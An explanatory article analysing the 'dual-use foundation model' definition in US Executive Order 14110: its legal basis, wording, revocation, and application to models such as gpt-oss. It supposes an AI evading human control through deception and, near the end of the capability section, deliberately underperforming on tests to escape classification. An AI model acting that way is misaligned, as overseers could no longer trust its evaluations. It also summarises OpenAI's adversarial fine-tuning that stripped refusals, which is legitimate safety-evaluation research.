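# The "dual-use foundation model" definition in US Executive Order 14110: wording, use, revocation and reuse

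## The 2023 order and the category it created

The "dual-use foundation model" was a category in United States federal policy from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. Section 3(k) of the order defined the category to cover large, general-purpose AI models that had seriously dangerous capabilities or that someone could easily modify to have them. The first danger it listed was making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 39-page order also dealt with visas for AI workers, civil rights, health care and federal hiring. The definition remained in use after the revocation. Members of Congress have copied it into bills, while state legislators, and Trump himself in 2026, chose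 other wording to address much the same worry.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to the government's own departments. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. In *Executive Orders*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress), Richards (2021) traces the practice to George Washington, who asked his department heads for a clear account of their affairs.

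An executive order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already has. That power comes either from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's role, or from a statute in which Congress delegates power to him. Orders on domestic matters usually need a statute. In 1952, for example, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because it found no basis for it in the Constitution or any act of Congress.

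An executive order binds agencies more directly than companies because officials such as the Secretary of Commerce work for the president and have to carry out his lawful instructions. Richards quotes a House committee's 1957 statement that executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". To impose requirements on a company, the president needs an agency with statutory authority to act.

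For AI developers, that statute was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness for defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that ran the reporting programme, explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS, and BIS put the questions to companies. Even the most demanding passage of the 2023 order is addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, who "shall require" reports from companies. A closing provision, section 13(c), adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government or "any other person", so a citizen could not have relied on it to sue a developer that failed to report.

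An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it. A new president can revoke one just by signing another, with no waiting period and no need to consult anyone outside the executive branch. Richards gives the example of a rule that made federal contractors post notices about union membership. The first President Bush imposed it in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, the second President Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

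Congress can prevent a later president from undoing an executive order's terms by writing them into a statute, as it did with some sanctions on Russia. It had not done so for the 2023 order when Trump revoked it through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

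### The technical vocabulary

Section 3(k) is written in the language of machine learning, and five terms are enough to read it.

A *foundation model* is an AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Many earlier systems did only one task, so a developer would train one model to filter spam and another to translate. A foundation model can do both, and much else that nobody specifically trained it for. Self-supervision makes this practical, because the model learns by predicting missing pieces of raw data. For example, it guesses a hidden word in a sentence, is corrected, and repeats this across a large part of the web. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field,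 points out that nobody has to label the examples by hand. The training data can therefore be enormous.

*Parameters* are the numbers inside a model that the training software adjusts slightly after each wrong prediction. Their final values determine how the model responds to anything a user types. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Bommasani and colleagues used as an example, has 175 billion parameters.

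*Model weights* are, for most purposes, the same as parameters. People tend to say "parameters" when counting them and "weights" when referring to the file that a company stores, guards or publishes. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but someone else with the weights can use it to remove the refusals. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that training a foundation model could cost tens of millions of dollars, while modifying one could cost a few hundred. His estimate appeared in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated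 copy of the order published three days after the signing.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten (10<sup>26</sup> is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so it is a rough measure of a model's scale, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The order does not mention compute in section 3(k), but uses it in section 4.2 as a temporary test for which models companies had to report.

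### Section 3(k), piece by piece

The definition consists of one long sentence with three examples, followed by one short sentence. It has nine parts.

Four criteria describe the kind of model:

1. Its developers trained it on "broad data".
2. It "generally uses self-supervision".
3. It has "at least tens of billions of parameters".
4. People can apply it "across a wide range of contexts".

One test concerns what the model can do:

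5. It "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Three examples illustrate such tasks:

6. CBRN weapons: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, synthesize, acquire or use them.
7. Cyber operations: enabling powerful attacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against many kinds of target.
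8. Evasion of control: letting a model escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A final sentence deals with safeguards:

9. A model still counts if its users receive it with technical protections that try to block the dangerous uses.

A model must meet all of items 1 to 4, but these are fairly undemanding, and the model behind an ordinary customer-service chatbot can meet them. Item 5 separates dangerous models from merely large ones. Its three examples follow the words "such as by", so matching one is enough, and a model could in principle qualify through some other serious risk that the drafters did not name.

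Without item 9, a developer could argue that a model trained to refuse questions about weapons lacks the capability to answer them. That argument is weak because fine-tuning is cheap, and Scharre said the drafters chose their wording on modification because safeguards are easy to train away. The definition therefore covers what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

Items 1, 2 and 4 of the description closely follow the 2021 definition by Bommasani and colleagues, including the word "generally" before self-supervision, but the minimum number of parameters was new. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had to apply the definition, noted in its *Glossary* that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without requiring tens of billions of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dual-use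 capabilities. NTIA still treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in its report. In agency documents from this period, "foundation model" may therefore mean either the narrow legal category or the broad technical one.

"Dual-use" is an older term from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists sensors, lasers and avionics as typical examples. Section 3(k) uses the same term but sets a different test, in which military usefulness is irrelevant. Even an AI model that greatly helped an air force would fall outside the category if it posed no serious risk of the kind in item 5.

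The drafters were writing largely for models that did not exist yet, and possibly no model met the definition on the day Biden signed the order. Scharre called all three example risks "somewhat speculative" at the time, though he saw early signs in the best models that later ones could have such abilities. NTIA called the third example risk "as-yet speculative".

### Where the order used the term

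After defining the category, Biden relied on it in three places, all of them in section 4, on safety and security.

- Section 4.1, on guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws or draw out dangerous behaviour. The guidelines were for AI developers in general and "especially" for developers of dual-use foundation models. NIST also had to extend its advice on secure software development to cover these models.
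- Section 4.2, on reporting. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, or that showed an intent to. Companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the weights, how they protected both, and the results of red-team tests.
- Section 4.6, on open weights. The Commerce Department, acting through the head of NTIA, had 270 days to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and to send the president a report with recommendations.

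The category triggered advice, disclosure and a study, but no ban or licensing requirement. Scharre noticed at once that companies needed no approval before releasing a model, and that the order did not say what would happen if the government read a company's test results and judged its safety measures inadequate.

The order's main provisions on weapons did not depend on the category. Section 4.4 dealt with AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in general. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons, consider how AI might help counter them, and tell the president which types of model posed a risk and how to regulate them. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which was to include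 generative models trained on biological data. Such a model could fall outside the section 3(k) definition, however dangerous it was, because its data and uses are narrow. Section 4.1(b), also without using the term, required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

Section 3(k) was therefore only part of the order's response to AI-assisted weapons. Its weapons clause helped determine which companies had to report and which models needed special guidance. Section 4.4 addressed the broader question of which AI systems, of any kind, might help someone build a weapon.

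### Timeline, October 2023 to 2026

The 2024 deadlines below are counted from the day of signing. The 2026 dates come from the Congressional Research Service, and the date of the formal notice to Congress comes from the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: The order appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
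- 26 January 2024: BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.
- 27 February 2024: Deadline for commissioning the National Academies' biosecurity study.
- 27 April 2024: Deadline for the Homeland Security evaluation of AI and CBRN threats.
- 26 July 2024: Deadline for NIST's red-teaming guidelines and for the report on open weights.
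- 11 September 2024: BIS proposes a rule that would require quarterly reports.
- 11 October 2024: The comment period on the proposed rule closes.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order.
- 17 March 2025: The White House formally notifies the Speaker of the House of the revocation.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute at NIST becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- March 2026: The National Policy Framework for AI appears, with recommendations to Congress.
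- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which creates the category "covered frontier model" but leaves it undefined.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues a companion memorandum on AI in national security.
- By 9 July 2026: A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, is in circulation.
- 1 August 2026: Deadline for agencies to define "covered frontier model" and to set up a voluntary review of such models before release.

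## Which models counted: generality, size and capability

A model that failed any one of the four descriptive criteria was outside the category, however dangerous it was. Section 3 of the order defines "omics", "watermarking" and "floating-point operation", but not key terms in the test such as "broad data", "self-supervision", "easily" and "high levels of performance". Anyone applying the test had to rely on the ordinary meaning of these terms, on the Stanford paper that supplied much of the wording, and on remarks by agencies that had to use the test.

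### Broad data, self-supervision and a wide range of contexts

"Broad data" most naturally refers to variety, not quantity. A billion recorded chess games are a lot of data, but all of one kind. The criterion therefore excludes specialist models, such as those trained only on medical scans, weather records or protein sequences. It is less clear whether it excludes a model trained on all of the biological literature plus a large collection of gene sequences. A 2025 California law uses a similar phrase, "broad data set". In *Lineage Entries*, a set of essays on legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the phrase under-defined and expected disputes over it.

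"Generally uses self-supervision" excludes models that learn mainly from examples labelled by people, such as an image classifier trained on captioned photographs. The phrase does not separate general models from specialist ones, which can also use self-supervision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* noted in 2021 that researchers were already applying the methods behind language models to proteins and organic molecules.

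The word "generally" could mean that most of a particular model's training must be self-supervised, or only that models of this kind usually learn that way. The difference matters more now than in 2023 because developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and the training software rewards good results. On the first reading, a developer that spent more on reinforcement learning than on text prediction could argue that its model no longer qualified. The second reading rules out that argument and better fits the Stanford definition, where the phrase appears in brackets as a comment on the whole class.

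"Applicable across a wide range of contexts" concerns what people can do with the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on a similar category, "general-purpose AI model", give examples of models that are too narrow to qualify, such as those that transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music, even if training them took a great deal of computing. The American wording would probably exclude the same models. Because it says "applicable" rather than "applied", a general language model still meets the criterion when an airline uses it only to run a booking assistant.

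### The size floor

The remaining descriptive criterion, "at least tens of billions of parameters", gives no exact number, though it looks like the most precise of the four. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition. But the plural "tens" could also mean at least 20 billion, so it is unclear whether a model with 12 billion meets the criterion.

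There was a reasonable case for setting a minimum number of parameters. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that parameter counts are objective, easy to verify and correlated with capability. But a count is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. The European Union's AI Act lists the number of parameters as one of several factors for regulators to weigh, whereas section 3(k) of the order makes it a strict minimum, so it can only exclude models from the category.

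Two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 show how much the relationship between size and capability had already changed. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active at each step | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, with tools) | 97.9% | 98.7% |
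| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, with tools) | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Short factual questions, no web access (SimpleQA) | 16.8% | 6.7% |

The smaller model has less than a fifth of the larger one's parameters but keeps up with it in mathematics and coding. It is worse at recalling facts, which suggests that size still matters for stored knowledge, although a model that can search the web needs less stored knowledge. The smaller model also runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. In 2023, a reader might have taken "tens of billions of parameters" to mean a model that needed a data centre.

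Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on more text, training it on the outputs of a larger model (distillation), or letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that longer reasoning undermines rules based on the scale of initial training, and the same criticism applies to a minimum parameter count. A model with 9 billion parameters would fall outside the category even if it were as capable as the best models of 2023.

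The table's second row raises a separate problem. Both models use a design called *mixture of experts*, which divides most of the parameters into groups. For each word or word fragment, a small routing component picks a few groups in each layer (four out of 128 in the larger model) and leaves the rest idle. Both models meet the size minimum if all parameters are counted, but neither does if only the active ones are.

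The total parameter count is the better reading, because the drafters wrote "contains" and a model contains its idle parameters too. NTIA seems to have assumed this reading when it called Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, "a dual-use foundation model". This is weak evidence, though, because the agency used the term for foundation models in general and was not saying it had found Mixtral to be dangerous.

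### High performance at dangerous tasks

*Legal Considerations* describes the test of what a model can do as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. The model has to show "high levels of performance" at a task that poses a serious risk.

The order named no benchmark or comparison group for "high" performance, so the standard could be a novice, a specialist or the previous generation of models. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b and several other models in 2025, all of them beat the average human score on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but all scored below the median expert at finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. An official could have called the same model's performance high or not, depending on which test they used. *Legal Considerations* concludes that nobody can determine objectively whether performance is high, unlike the size of a training run.

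A developer can count a model's parameters before training starts but can measure most of its capabilities only afterwards. This is one reason the reporting duty covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and used a computing threshold in place of the capability test.

### What "easily modified" could mean

The phrase "could be easily modified" leaves out who does the modifying, and with what resources. Cost, skill and time all bear on it.

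A modification that costs a few hundred dollars, as Scharre had in mind for retraining a model, is clearly easy, and one that costs tens of millions is not, but section 3(k) gives no guidance on the amounts in between. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, did set a figure, though for a different purpose. Under its final version, fine-tuning would have created a new regulated model if it used enough computing power and cost more than $10 million. The bill would therefore have covered the modified model when the modification was expensive, whereas section 3(k) covered the original model when the modification was cheap.

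NTIA found that customising a model takes much less technical knowledge than training one, and expected the gap to widen. Only one person needs that knowledge, because someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model can post the result online for others to download. People have already done this with many open models. The "non-experts" in the weapons clause are the people who would use a model to pursue a weapon, and the definition does not require the person who modifies it to be a non-expert too.

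The definition sets no time limit for a modification to count as easy. An afternoon's work would surely count and a year's would not, but a month of work by a small team might or might not.

Keeping a model's weights private would be a poor defence against the claim that it can be modified, because the drafters did not limit the test to modification by outsiders. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, a thief could copy the weights, and the developer can retrain the model. Any of these could be enough to meet the test.

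### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI considered a similar question before releasing the gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that testing a model as released is not enough when anyone can retrain it. They therefore tried, as an attacker might, to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

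The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further on specialist material in each field and gave it tools such as a web browser. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who had strong training software and could spend seven figures in US dollars on computing, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

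The modified gpt-oss-120b improved substantially in biology but barely in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach that threshold in either field, and OpenAI released the weights.

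Few people would call this modification easy. According to OpenAI, the original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that is about $4.2 million, so the imagined attacker's budget was comparable to the computing cost of that run. This makes the negative result more useful, because if an expensive and expert effort does not produce the dangerous capability, a cheap one presumably will not either, and nobody has to decide what counts as "easily". A positive result would have been much harder to interpret under section 3(k), because lawyers would have had to argue about whether a modification that took a million dollars and a team of specialists was "easy".

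The result is an imperfect upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little specialist data, that their tools were fairly basic, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, though it asked outside reviewers to check the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Its "High" threshold resembles the weapons clause but is not the same test, and the finding covers one model from 2025. The researchers warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. The industry has not settled on this kind of testing either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

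### Why refusals and filters made no difference

OpenAI's experiment illustrates why the drafters added the final sentence of section 3(k), on safeguards. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. An official who had tested only the released version would have concluded that the model couldn't answer the questions.

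The final sentence adds little for open-weight models, since their refusals are so easy to remove that the words "easily modified" already cover them. It matters more for closed models, because a company may screen questions and answers with separate software that customers cannot remove. Without the final sentence, the company could argue that the model and its filters together were safe and so outside the definition. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society, in his essay for Lenhart and colleagues, describes the definition as "indifferent to stated intent or safeguards".

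Removing dangerous material before training is arguably different from filtering a finished model, because a model that never saw the material may lack the ability altogether, whereas a filter only hides it. If testing confirmed that the ability was absent, and nobody could easily put the knowledge back, the model would not meet the definition's capability requirement, and the sentence on safeguards would not change that. It is unclear whether this works in practice. OpenAI halved the amount of biology-related text in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable one trained without that reduction.

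### The examples and "such as by"

The words "such as by" make the three examples illustrations, so a model could qualify because of a danger that the drafters did not name. None of the three is mainly about the economy, for instance, although the definition lists "national economic security" among the things at risk. A model that could reliably crash a payments system by exploiting traders' behaviour, without hacking, might have qualified.

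Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it. Here the examples are weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and loss of human control, which suggests that an official could have applied the definition only to comparably serious risks. Singh likewise places disinformation, privacy and discrimination outside the definition, since Biden dealt with them elsewhere in the order.

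The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, objected in comments on a government draft that used the term that almost any tool is "dual use" and that the definition implied a presumption of harmfulness. The first objection is a fair criticism of the name but not of the definition, which requires high performance at tasks that pose serious risks and would not cover a spreadsheet. But the definition did leave officials a lot of discretion, because its examples were open-ended and it did not define "high" or "easily".

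The cyber example does not cover a model that only drafts convincing scam emails, or one that finds software flaws but cannot exploit them. Unlike the weapons clause, it does not mention non-experts, so it could cover a model that only helped skilled hackers. In 2025, OpenAI expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from this kind of user, advanced attackers using AI to work at a larger scale. Its modified gpt-oss-120b was far from posing that danger, as it completed none of the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints.

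The drafters did not specify who would be evading control in the human-control example. NTIA took it to be the AI system itself, and considered the risk remote in 2024 partly because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. The software-repair scores in the table above suggest that this reason quickly became outdated. The example also creates a problem for the capability test as a whole, because a model that could deceive its overseers might deliberately do badly when tested and so appear to fall outside the category.

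### Three models compared

Three invented models serve as examples. The first is a large general chatbot with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trained on web text and taught to refuse questions about weapons. The second is a small general model with 8 billion parameters, trained the same way, whose weights are public. The third is a specialised protein model with 30 billion parameters, trained only on protein sequences to predict hidden parts of each sequence.

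| Criterion | Large chatbot | Small general model | Protein model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad data | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Generally uses self-supervision | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Wide range of contexts | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| High performance at seriously risky tasks, now or after easy modification | Needs testing | Cannot change the result | Cannot change the result |
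| Outcome | In, if testing shows the capability | Out | Out |

Whether the chatbot meets the definition depends only on the capability test, and its refusals do not exempt it. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A developer that took that view of its own model would have struggled to argue that the model fell outside section 3(k).

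The small model falls outside the definition only because of its size. If its developer released a 25-billion-parameter version that performed no better, that version would meet the size criterion and the capability test would then apply, although the danger would be the same.

The protein model falls outside the definition because it is narrow, even though narrow biological models were among the main worries at the time. In CNAS's annotated copy of the order, Tim Fist called them "a pretty clear way" for someone to cause a lot of harm in the near term. The drafters addressed them separately in the reporting section, which set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

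Combining models makes the outcome harder to predict. If the large chatbot learns to operate the protein model as a tool, its skill in doing so is arguably part of its own performance, so the combination could bring the chatbot into the category. If the small model operates the protein model instead, the two would stay outside the category even if they did the dangerous task just as well. Section 3(k) applies to an "AI model", which the order defines as one component of an information system, and neither component meets the criteria.

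## The weapons clause, word by word

The weapons clause concerns models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for people without expertise who want to design, make, obtain or use a CBRN weapon. Similar phrases were already in use when Biden signed the order, and comparing the clause with them helps show what the drafters added.

### Earlier versions of the phrase

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team their major new models with special attention to several dangers, the first being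 biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

That sentence does not contain the words "nuclear", "substantially" or "non-experts". The companies were agreeing on subjects to investigate, and a tester can investigate how a model helps with weapons without deciding how much help is too much, or for whom. Section 3(k) needed a cut-off because it had to separate the models it covered from those it did not.

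A white paper from the same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to their wording. It gave four examples of capabilities that might make a model dangerous enough to regulate. The first was "allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons". The others were personalised disinformation, catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". Section 3(k) omits disinformation but lists the other three in the same order, and the last is almost word for word the same. The drafters probably knew the paper or worked from a common source, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove it. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

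The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes it as building on the July commitments, which the company had signed. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the July phrase, adding nuclear weapons and the words "including for non-state actors". The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, attributes nearly the same phrase to "international approaches". It names no type of actor and, like the G7 code, omits the comma between "design" and "acquisition".

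Biden's order contains a second version of the phrase in section 4.2(a)(i)(C), which concerns the test results that companies had to report. That passage covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication, the same four subjects in the same order as in the July commitments. The definition and the reporting duty therefore seem to come from different sources, which would explain why the definition refers to "non-experts" and the reporting duty to "non-state actors".

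| Text | Weapons | Whose barrier | Activities | How much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | New biological or chemical | A non-expert's | Design and synthesize | Enough to "allow" it |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Not stated | Development, design, acquisition or use | Not stated |
| Order, section 3(k)(i) | CBRN | Non-experts' | Design, synthesize, acquire or use | "Substantially" |
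| Order, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) | Biological | Non-state actors' | Development, acquisition and use | Not stated |
| G7 code, October 2023 | CBRN | Anyone's, "including" non-state actors' | Development, design, acquisition or use | Not stated |

Little is public about who wrote which part. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited a Politico report in a hostile letter to the president of RAND, a research organisation. According to that report, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the phrase about non-state actors. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter does not identify who wrote the definitions in section 3.

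### "Substantially"

The word "substantially" excludes trivial help, such as correcting a novice's spelling, but the drafters gave no scale or unit for measuring how far a model lowers the barrier. An official could measure the share of novices who succeed, the time they need, the money they spend, or the number of people in the world who could manage the task. These measures can give different results. For example, a model might halve the time a project takes without enabling anyone who could not have finished it before.

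Anderljung and colleagues had used "allowing", which suggests that a person can now do something they couldn't do before. The order's phrase, "substantially lowering", also covers help that leaves most novices failing, if noticeably more of them succeed. It is broader in that respect but harder to apply, because someone has to judge the size of a partial improvement.

Section 3(k) also requires "high" performance and a "serious risk", which would exclude a model that makes poisoning someone only slightly easier, but the order sets no scale for measuring these terms either.

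"Substantially" is also easy to drop in paraphrase. In the public safety chapter of its report on open weights, NTIA described the danger as lowering the barrier for non-experts to "design and access information about" such weapons. This left out "substantially" and added access to information, which is much easier to provide than a workable design. NTIA was introducing a subject and had no power to amend the definition, but a reader who knew the clause only from that chapter would think the category much larger than it was.

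### "Lowering the barrier", compared with what?

Lowering a barrier means making it lower than it was before or would otherwise be. The clause contains no baseline for that comparison, and at least three are plausible.

Almost any competent chatbot lowers the barrier for a person who has no outside help. The test is more demanding if the comparison is with a person who already has search engines and textbooks. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NTIA to consider the risks of open models "over and above existing technologies such as the internet" and older biology software. Researchers often call this added risk the marginal risk.

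The third candidate is the best AI model already available. The problem is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model. No single increase would seem dramatic, but after ten releases the chance would be about six times what it was. If officials always compared a model with its predecessor, they might never find a substantial change.

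A fixed baseline without AI avoids that result, and it also keeps a dangerous model within the definition when other companies have already released similar ones. Over time, however, a growing number of ordinary models would meet the definition by offering help that anyone could already get from an old model with public weights, and the government would learn little from reports about them. Search engines also increasingly answer questions with AI, so testers are having to construct an artificial "internet without AI". The fixed baseline still seems the better reading, because the definition is about what a model can do, which does not change when a competitor releases another.

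Another difficulty is that the clause refers to "the barrier" in the singular, while a person who wants a weapon faces several obstacles, including missing knowledge, a lack of practical skill, and the need for materials and equipment. It is unclear whether a model that removes only the first has lowered "the barrier". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that a person may be able to plan an attack well and still lack the ability or the means to execute it. On a strict reading, better plans would not count as lowering the barrier unless more people could overcome all the obstacles.

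The centre did not find this very reassuring. Machines were doing a growing share of laboratory work, researchers could rent some of them remotely, and general AI models had proved able to direct laboratory robots. As practical skill becomes easier to buy, knowledge makes up more of the remaining obstacle, so the same advice from a model could matter more in later years. A model's status under the clause could therefore change even if nobody altered the model.

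### "Non-experts"

The order does not define "non-expert." Most of the difficult cases lie between someone with no scientific training and a clear expert, such as a chemist who has spent a career on toxic agents. They include a biology student, a hospital laboratory technician, a software engineer who reads scientific papers, and a physicist who has taken up virology.

Expertise presumably has to relate to the weapon in question. A skilled virologist knows no more about nuclear engineering than most educated people, so it would be odd to treat her as an expert on nuclear weapons. On this reading, nearly everyone is a non-expert for most of the weapons in the clause. A model can therefore "lower the barrier" for highly trained people by helping them work in a neighbouring field, which may be a more realistic danger than teaching a complete beginner.

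The clause does not mention teams. Five amateurs working with one trained chemist might learn more from a model than the amateurs or the chemist would alone, because the chemist can tell good answers from bad ones. That gain would not count if the team were classed as expert, but classing it as non-expert would stretch the term's meaning.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security feared that future models would help scientists, and possibly people with no scientific background, create pathogens that could start a pandemic. It also feared that models could make state weapons programmes cheaper, or help capable groups produce something worse than they otherwise could. The weapons clause leaves out most of these concerns. Because the three examples are only illustrations, an official could still have argued that a model posed a serious risk by helping experts, but would have had to do so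 without the clause's support.

There is still a reason to single out non-experts. Few experts could make such weapons, and many of them work in institutions where colleagues might notice an attempt. If the ability spread to a much larger population, it would reach more people who have violent aims and whom nobody is watching. Later bills in Congress included a version of the clause covering "experts or non-experts", which removes the restriction to non-experts.

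### "Design, synthesize, acquire, or use"

The clause joins the four activities with "or", and does the same with the four kinds of weapon. Read literally, it covers sixteen combinations, and any one of them is enough. A model that helped novices acquire a chemical weapon, but not design, synthesize or use one, would qualify.

The verbs do not suit all four kinds of weapon equally well. People speak of synthesizing chemicals and genetic material, but not normally of synthesizing a nuclear bomb. The July commitments and the G7 code use "development", which covers building any of the four. Under section 3(k), help with assembling a radiological or nuclear weapon would have to count as help to "acquire" it or fall under the general language about serious risk.

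The word "or" creates a tension with the rest of the definition. A model that helps novices design a weapon they have no prospect of making meets the clause on a literal reading, but a design that stays on paper hardly poses a "serious risk to security". The clause and the risk requirement are consistent if help with one step is enough only when the other steps are within reach, perhaps because the person can buy what is missing or find a partner. That reading is sensible, but it would require an official to assess the whole route to a weapon, which the word "or" had seemed to make unnecessary.

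The clause has no casualty threshold. A crude chemical device that might injure a few people and a pathogen that might kill millions are both CBRN weapons in ordinary speech. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that policy for open models concentrate on the worst outcomes. It recommended asking whether a model could substantially speed up or simplify the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or the creation of new biological constructs, where either could start a pandemic. The proposal drops the distinction between experts and novices but keeps the word "substantially", so it would have left the uncertainty about that word in place.

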